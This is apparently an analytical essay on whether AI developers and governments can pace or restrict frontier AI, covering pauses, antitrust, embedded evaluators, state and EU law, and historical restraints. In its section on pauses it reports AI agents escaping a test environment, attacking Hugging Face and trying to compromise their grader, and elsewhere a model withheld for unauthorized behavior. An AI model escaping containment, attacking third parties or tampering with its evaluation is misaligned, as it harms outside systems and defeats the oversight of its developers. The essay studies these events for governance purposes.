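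Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that rivals copy good practices partly to attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few do, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit. This kind of pressure works best for practices that are cheap to copy.

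The February change also made later promises less believable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a similar case at OpenAI, which reportedly failed to give its team for aligning superhuman AI the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. Such episodes do harm because, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's caution slows its rivals only if they believe it will last.

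### Three pauses

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its next model, Astra, and slowed other development. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3, so rivals had little time to exploit the delay.

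On September 28 OpenAI halted the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. This is only weak evidence that a developer will sacrifice profit, because customers do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI was partly withholding a defective product. A developer of restricted systems would sometimes have to withhold a model that did exactly what customers asked.

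Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence because no incident forced it. The company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if progress was unsatisfactory. It also moved dozens of employees to safety and security work, and more than 100 were to follow.

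Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of the main Chinese ones. With rivals that close, the February policy would probably not have required Anthropic to wait. But the delay applied only to pretraining, so Anthropic could continue other research.

Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest AI model did not visibly hurt its share price. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The shares had been trading for only eleven days and may have risen for other reasons.

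According to the same report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely with the help of AI. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks and then resumed at the doubled speed, the company would advance about 1.8 times as far in a year as at the old speed. The delay shows that a leading developer can accept some restraint, but the company was still moving much faster than before.

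### Calls for everyone to slow down

During the summer, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fudenberg and Koh, they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. The letter did not bind any company to slow down.

On September 12 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI was speeding up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face suggested that a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that:

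- AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that this lets others check what the company does without slowing it down, and that any slowdown always depended on someone else. Amodei did later delay pretraining on his own, but he still rejects a full stop, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first.

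OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the same day that he agreed about pacing. He said of independent evaluators, "we will do the same," as quoted in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, wrote that Amodei was right. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Altman's promise is a clear case of a rival following an example of restraint, though it matched the part of the plan that slows development the least.

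Skeptics doubted both the developers' motives and the idea of pacing the frontier. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares, and argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier of AI capability. If he is right, companies could promise to pace it and then disagree about whether anyone had broken the promise.

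### What keeps an agreement in force

Rivals can sustain an agreement without outside enforcement if they prefer mutual restraint to unrestrained competition, can detect breaches, and can respond to them by removing the cheater's gains. A small calculation shows how these conditions interact.

Return to the two firms that each earn 10 with restricted systems, and treat these as annual profits. A firm that secretly drops the restriction earns 12 until its rival finds out. The rival then drops it as well, and both earn 8. Suppose that a breach comes to light at a constant rate of m a year and that firms discount future profits at a rate of r. Keeping the agreement is worth 10/r, while breaking it is worth

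(12 + 8m/r)/(r + m).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when m ≥ r, where m is the annual rate at which the rival would discover a breach and r is the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10 percent, this condition holds if the rival would discover a breach within ten years on average.

That is a generous limit, but it assumes that the cheat keeps no lasting advantage. If the cheat has built up a lead and still earns 9 a year once discovered, m must be at least 2r, and the average time to discovery must fall to five years. If it still earns 10, it loses nothing by being discovered, and even very quick detection will not deter it. AI developers may well be in this position, because a system built during the breach can help to build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder adds to the problem.

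Restrictions on outcomes are even harder to enforce because some breaches may be impossible to undo. If an inspector discovered a company staffed by a billion digital minds, shutting it down would remove its profits but might also kill a billion people. The inspector would have to judge an unfamiliar outcome, which the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Restraint as a breach of competition law

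A firm may slow down alone, or copy a rival's delay, without breaking competition law, but competitors that agree to slow down take a legal risk. Holland & Knight warn that US courts could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, may forbid. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, because it was designed for competitors that pool their research rather than agree to do less of it.

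A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument and left Congress to decide whether competition was undesirable. AI developers who agreed to build only restricted systems might face a stronger antitrust case than those who agreed to a delay, because they would be keeping a kind of product off the market permanently.

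*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways for developers to stop when a model shows dangerous capabilities:

- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree beforehand to pause under certain conditions.
- They agree to pause if any model fails tests by an auditor they all use.
- The law requires them to run tests and pause.

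Voluntary pauses carry the least legal risk, but each developer remains free to continue. An advance agreement gives rivals more assurance but exposes them to a lawsuit under competition law. Sharing an auditor does not necessarily remove that risk, since competitors can also collude through a third party. The proposal identifies competition law as a particularly important obstacle.

According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Amodei asked the government for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight also recommend involving the government and say that new legislation may be necessary. Even with a waiver, companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

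The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. Fixed costs could have that effect. A $50 million annual evaluation program would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $50 billion a year, but half at one that earns $100 million. Companies that profit from a restriction in this way have a selfish reason to keep it, which makes the agreement more stable but also strengthens the competition law case against it.

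### Checking chips, conduct and purposes

Inspectors can count chips, measure electricity use and estimate the size of a training run, but they cannot tell from these figures whether a system is restricted to familiar outcomes. The same chips can run a model that designs vaccines and one that plans a society of edited digital minds, and a single model may do either, depending on its instructions. An agreement would therefore need indirect ways to check whether a system is restricted.

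| Substitute | What outsiders can check | How a developer could evade it | Connection to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared rules | The wording, and any changes to it | Rewrite the rules or interpret them loosely | Direct, if the rules define unfamiliar outcomes |
| Outside evaluators | Training methods, instructions and internal use | Withhold records or choose lenient evaluators | Direct, if evaluators recognize a breach |
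| Compute limits | Chips, electricity and large training runs | Hide chips or use them more efficiently | Indirect, by slowing restricted and unrestricted systems alike |

Declared rules are the easiest substitute to adopt, but Anthropic's changes to its policy show how readily a developer can revise them. Mowshowitz says a company could satisfy a requirement to publish risk reports without taking it seriously. He notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California law, separate from its own policy.

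Outside evaluators can compare such rules with what a company does. Amodei says in the September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, that they could check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". Infobae reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, could speak directly to employees, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not remove findings just because they were unfavorable.

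By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property. The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. The American Conservative reports that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

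Even honest evaluators with full access must be able to recognize a breach. Suppose 2 percent of a company's projects aim at unfamiliar outcomes, and evaluators examine 100 projects at random. If they recognize every breach, they have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If they recognize only one breach in ten, the chance falls to 18 percent, and they would have to examine about 1,000 projects to raise it back to 87 percent. More access can make up for a vague definition of "unfamiliar" only if it lets evaluators examine far more of the company's work.

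Breaches must also have consequences once they are found. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at an AI company can publish a damaging report, which may drive away customers or staff, but cannot order the company to stop.

Compute limits require less judgment, but they are poorly suited to enforcing the restriction. Forecasting remote effects may take extra computing power, so a limit could handicap restricted systems more than unrestricted ones. It could also miss breaches. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* observes that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei concedes that developers may be able to game limits on inputs such as compute.

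### What governments agreed in 2026

On September 29 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Robust Internal Control* (NDTV Profit, September 2026) reports that it is voluntary and has no legal force. Amodei says it encouraged steps across the industry similar to embedded evaluators. The accord may therefore help rivals detect carelessness, but it doesn't give anyone the power to punish careless companies.

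The United States and China took a smaller step. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month. The channel can prevent misunderstandings and the dialogue can lead to an agreement, but neither limits what a country may build.

It is also unclear whether the two governments prefer mutual restraint. Romero reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins." The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. The *New Indian Express* relates Trump's view to the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which two states find it harder to pause when the winner's prize is larger. Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that the United States can slow down without losing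 its lead. In the model, though, a trailing state stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and the *New Indian Express* notes that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

Governments could respond to a breach more harshly than by publishing a report. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China by threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers. Such a threat could remove the gain from cheating, but it would be dangerous where the evidence was ambiguous, because a government might attack a data center whose operator had broken no rule.

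### Two arms agreements

Amodei compares a possible speed limit on AI that improves itself to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replies that satellites can count missiles, but nobody outside a company can measure its rate of self-improvement. Rivals that limit only what they can count can also keep competing on what they leave unlimited. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries added warheads.

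The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 worked better within its limits. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the atmosphere but continued underground. France and China did not sign, and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty held between the main rivals because each could detect a breach and respond with its own tests, and because neither had to stop developing weapons.

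The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, had none of these advantages. It bans biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, so whether a laboratory breaks the rule depends on its purpose, and the same equipment can produce vaccines or weapons. The convention created no inspectorate. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet government signed the convention and secretly expanded its weapons program. When anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992.

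A limit on very large training runs partly resembles the test ban, because such runs need many chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders may be able to detect. A restriction to familiar outcomes is closer to the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would have to judge what a system was for, even though its equipment and software also have innocent uses. Firms might also be more tempted to cheat than the Soviet Union was, because they can openly sell the results of an unfamiliar outcome, while the Soviet biological weapons program had no commercial market.

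Negotiators could make such a restriction easier to check by banning a few visible activities that lead to unfamiliar outcomes. For instance, they might limit how many digital minds a company may run, if inspectors could estimate that number from its computing power. Rivals could then respond to a breach before it transformed an economy. But developers would have a strong incentive to shift to activities the agreement didn't cover, as nuclear powers did with underground tests and extra warheads.

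## Laws that bind every competitor

An agreement binds only the firms that sign it, but a law can bind every firm that sells in a market. If all of them must sell restricted systems, none loses customers there to a less constrained rival, though they may all sell less because the product is worse or more expensive.

In the earlier example, two firms each earn 10 a year with restricted systems, and either can gain 2 by dropping the restriction, whatever the other does. An expected penalty above 2 outweighs that gain, so neither firm has to trust the other. If inspectors catch one breach in ten, the fine must exceed 20, which is two years' profit. A statute also avoids the antitrust problem, because Congress may limit competition in ways that competitors may not.

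A law that binds every competitor in one market leaves less constrained companies with their advantage elsewhere. Suppose a less constrained company earns 20 percent more than a restricted one in every country, and both make 60 percent of their sales in a market that then requires the restriction. The average advantage falls to 8 percent. If the original advantage made the less constrained company grow 2 percentage points a year faster, the difference in growth falls in proportion, to 0.8 points. The restricted company's share of their combined output then takes about 275 years, instead of 110, to fall from half to a tenth.

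### Sellers that comply, firms that leave and states that ignore the law

A law can bind foreign companies that want to sell in the market it covers. Suppose a foreign developer earns $10 billion a year elsewhere and could earn another $4 billion in the regulated market with a restricted system. Maintaining a separate version for that market would cost $1 billion a year. The developer would earn more by restricting its system everywhere only if doing so reduced its earnings elsewhere by less than $1 billion a year.

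| Developer's choice | Annual profit if the restriction costs 5% elsewhere | Annual profit if it costs 20% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the regulated market | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Sell a restricted version only there | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Sell the restricted version everywhere | $13.5 billion | $12 billion |

The developer complies in both cases, but it restricts its system worldwide only if doing so costs little. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of European rules through the market the Brussels effect. In 2004, the seed company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat, partly because North American farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Two kinds of wheat are hard to keep apart in silos and ships. An AI developer can separate two versions of a model much more easily, so it would probably restrict only the version it sells in the regulated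 market.

A law that applies where companies develop AI, rather than where they sell it, gives them a reason to move. If relocating costs $1 billion and a company discounts future profits at 10 percent, it would move to escape a restriction that costs it $200 million a year, because escaping for good is worth $2 billion. It would stay if the restriction cost $50 million a year, because escaping would be worth $500 million.

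AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that companies rarely move in this way. Most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys one of these clusters, it usually does not re-form in another country. The essay concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that people can send a finished system as software, but it points out that the United States often applies its laws to people abroad.

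If the law applies to sales, a company gains nothing in the regulated market by moving abroad. But customers in that market can still buy goods that foreign companies made with unrestricted systems. If a foreign company uses such a system to find a cheaper way to make steel, customs officers cannot tell by inspecting the steel that the system was used.

A rival state that builds AI for its own army and companies may not need to sell it abroad, in which case another country's law requiring restricted systems would not reduce its growth advantage. The regulating countries could withhold something the rival needs, since AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain. But a shortage of chips, like any limit on computing power, would slow the rival without steering it toward familiar outcomes.

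### What current statutes require

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it has its headquarters. Since August 2025, these companies have had to document new models, give information to businesses that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

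The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a company, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

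New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the findings.

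The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a core regulatory template, so they place similar burdens on the largest developers. But the penalties are light. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue of $50 billion could face an EU fine of $1.5 billion, 500 times the Illinois maximum.

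None of these laws forbids an outcome because it is unfamiliar. California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Gradually automating nearly all work does not cause such an incident, and neither does staffing a company with digital minds.

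The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader, because it includes foreseeable negative effects on "society as a whole". A regulator could use it against a transformation of society, but would have to show that the effects were negative. People have no shared judgment about unfamiliar outcomes. The AI Act also bans a few specific practices, such as scoring people on their social behavior in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. People could recognize these practices as harmful before AI existed.

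The state laws could still help a developer that wants to restrict outcomes. Under the Illinois bill, a developer faces a penalty if it violates its own published framework. If the developer wrote the restriction into its framework as a safeguard against catastrophe, the state could enforce it, and rivals would have more reason to believe the developer would keep to it. The protection is limited because the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer would also take on a legal risk that less constrained rivals avoid.

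All these laws make exceptions for governments. California's excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU AI Act excludes military, defense and national security uses. Governments, the buyers most likely to want new forms of power, can therefore avoid rules that apply to ordinary customers.

### State laws under federal pressure

The state laws may not survive. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), a December 2025 executive order required the attorney general to create a task force to challenge such laws in court. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, after the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued and before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements. Competitive and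 political pressure can therefore weaken a law, much as it can weaken a company's pledge.

Congress may settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors proposed a change in November that would let stricter state laws stand. The bill would then set a national minimum, and states could add stricter rules, which might include a restriction on outcomes.

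Companies object to rules that differ between states. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. That threat is more credible against a small state than against California or a national law, because a company loses more by leaving a large market.

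### How a law could define an unfamiliar outcome

Some laws already regulate novelty. In the EU, a food is "novel" if people there did not eat it to a significant degree before May 15, 1997. Before selling a novel food, a company must get authorization, which usually involves a safety assessment. A food with at least 25 years of safe use outside the EU can qualify for a simpler procedure.

A law on AI outcomes would need those same elements and several others. Lawmakers would have to choose the scale at which they judge an outcome, since a four-day week may be familiar in one company but not in a whole economy. They would also have to decide how far ahead a developer must forecast its system's effects, and how probable an unfamiliar outcome must be before the developer has to stop. Eradicating malaria would be unprecedented too, so the law would have to either allow new outcomes that people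 can easily judge to be good or create a quick way to approve them.

Responsibility is harder to assign than in food law, where one company sells the product. If 1,000 firms each eliminate 0.1 percent of jobs, no single firm has changed society. The law could give each firm a quota, or it could set a limit for the whole economy and stop new automation once the total reaches that limit.

Lawmakers could avoid some of this by prohibiting particular results. A 1998 Council of Europe protocol bans any intervention that seeks to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Because the ban is defined by its result, it covers cloning methods not yet invented. But this works only because the drafters could imagine that result in advance, and lawmakers cannot be sure of doing the same for every unfamiliar outcome.

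### Whether strict rules sink the firms under them

Economists have studied environmental rules for decades because these rules also impose costs on some firms and not on their rivals elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, found that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms build plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. The effects are small compared with those of other influences on production.

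Small average effects can hide considerable losses. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) compares factories in counties that had failed federal air-quality standards, and so faced stricter rules, with factories elsewhere. It estimates that the rules reduced the productivity of polluting plants by 4.8 percent, after correcting for price changes and plant closures. It puts the annual cost at about $21 billion, or 8.8 percent of manufacturing profits, which is a substantial burden but one that most firms can survive.

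Relocation was easier within one country. In an earlier study, Greenstone found that counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries over 15 years, relative to other counties. Some of those jobs may have moved to the other counties, so the figure overstates the national loss. It still suggests that a firm is more likely to leave a strict jurisdiction when a lenient one shares its language, currency and customers.

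Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules could make firms more competitive by leading them to discover waste and invent better methods. The weak form of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis, is that rules spur innovation, and the strong form is that the gains exceed the cost of compliance. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) tested both with a survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven wealthy countries and found strong support for the weak form but none for the strong one. Dechezleprêtre and Sato reached a similar conclusion.

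Strict regulation does not always make firms less productive. Eli Berman and Linda Bui (2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive between 1987 and 1992, under some of the strictest air-pollution rules in the country, while productivity at other American refineries fell. A law requiring restricted AI systems might similarly lead developers to forecast consequences better, which would also help customers. But rivals abroad could copy the forecasting methods without adopting the restriction.

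These studies are better evidence about laws that require testing and disclosure than about a restriction on outcomes. A refinery can still sell gasoline after it cuts its emissions, but a restricted developer has to give up some products. CCIA, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI rules would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence of what the rules actually cost.

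### Cloned people, modified crops and supersonic airliners

Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Thirty years later, there is no verified case of a cloned person. Dozens of countries ban reproductive cloning. The United States has no federal statute against it, but the Food and Drug Administration claims authority to stop it. Doctors who tried it would also risk their careers.

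Nobody has a credible estimate of the advantage given up by not cloning people, but it was probably small. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and a government that cloned its best soldiers would wait nearly 20 years for recruits. Cloning was also dangerous and inefficient, and Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A related restraint was broken in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and few others seem to have followed him openly.

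Julian Park and colleagues (2011) estimated that EU farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more a year if they could grow genetically modified crops where these were useful. That is a large sum for the farmers concerned but well under 1 percent of EU agricultural output. The EU requires authorization for each crop, and since 2015 member states have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory. Most have banned the one modified maize that EU farmers grow, which is planted mainly in Spain.

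The restraint has lasted since the late 1990s, even though the World Trade Organization ruled against European delays in 2006. It limits cultivation much more than consumption, because European livestock farmers import large amounts of modified soy. It may be loosening, since EU negotiators provisionally agreed in December 2025 to ease the rules for many gene-edited plants.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land outlasted the technology it was written for. In 1973 the government banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over the country because the shock waves rattled windows and disturbed people on the ground. Concorde could have roughly halved a six-hour flight from New York to Los Angeles. A traveler who values an hour at $100 might have paid about $300 more for the faster trip, but Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary airliner.

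The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land, but the Soviet Union flew passengers across its own territory in the supersonic Tu-144. It stopped in 1978, after 55 scheduled passenger flights, because the aircraft was unreliable and expensive. The American ban survived partly because nobody was making money from the flights it prohibited. In January 2025, the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground, and in June President Trump ordered regulators to repeal the ban. The rule had limited speed, which officials could measure easily, instead of noise, which was the actual harm, so the case for it weakened once engineers separated the two.

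### Whether AI is too valuable to hold back

One objection is that these technologies offered far less than AI does. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects directly relevant cases, in which actors could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives estimates for three cases.

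| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions and local protest |
| Infecting volunteers to test COVID-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards |

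Geoengineering is the most striking case because one country could do it alone. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year, while a large country would eventually gain at least tens of billions. No large country has done it, but most of the benefit lies decades ahead, so countries have not yet faced the strongest incentive to try.

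A more serious weakness, which Korzekwa (2023) identifies in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is that it is often unclear whether anyone could have captured the value. A vaccine maker that finished two months earlier might have saved many lives without earning much more, and cleaner air from nuclear power benefits people who never pay the power company. AI developers do capture value. Anthropic's sales in the second quarter of 2026 were more than ten times the highest estimate of what EU farmers lose in a year.

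AI Impacts replies that governments do not know that AI will bring the gains its developers promise, since every new technology comes with similar promises. That reply is weaker now than it was in 2023, because governments can now see the sales figures. A better reply is that companies whose AI is restricted to familiar outcomes could still sell software, drugs and most of what customers now buy. They would give up only the extra profit from unfamiliar outcomes, which is probably small today but may grow.

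In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that people usually expect too little restraint because historians and the public remember dangerous technologies that spread and forget those that nobody built. Some restraint needed hardly any enforcement. Investors in England neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. But AI earns money at every stage, and Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a technology had a long and uncertain path to completion and no profitable uses along the way.

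Korzekwa thinks norms are especially effective when they support enforceable rules. A company that built a nuclear reactor without permission would be fined and would also lose its reputation. Regulators also have little reason to take chances, since people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful. A regulator of AI outcomes with the same incentives would probably enforce the restriction strictly, and might refuse many new outcomes that would be beneficial.

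Holding back a technology can also keep it from becoming attractive. American nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Regulation and protest then reduced construction, so builders learned less and costs rose. If laws kept companies from deploying AI systems that produce unfamiliar outcomes, the methods for producing those outcomes might improve slowly, and the performance gap between these systems and restricted ones might stay small. Korzekwa is unsure that this would happen with AI, because developers may be able to make dangerous systems more capable without deploying them widely.

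Restraints also differ in how many breaches they can survive. Two nuclear plants create roughly twice the risk of one, and a few fields of modified maize in Spain leave most European farming unchanged. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case regulation as successful as that of nuclear power would still be inadequate. A single breach could also be too many if it leads to an unfamiliar outcome that spreads. If a country let one company create a billion digital minds, those minds might soon be able to vote, own property and start their own companies.

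Most of the restraints that AI Impacts has studied have lasted about 50 years. A restriction to familiar outcomes might need to last much longer, depending on how quickly people learn to judge new kinds of societies. AI Impacts suggests that an institution survives for centuries only if each generation persuades the next to maintain it. A law could keep the restriction in place for the first 50 years, and in that time people would see how countries without the law fared.
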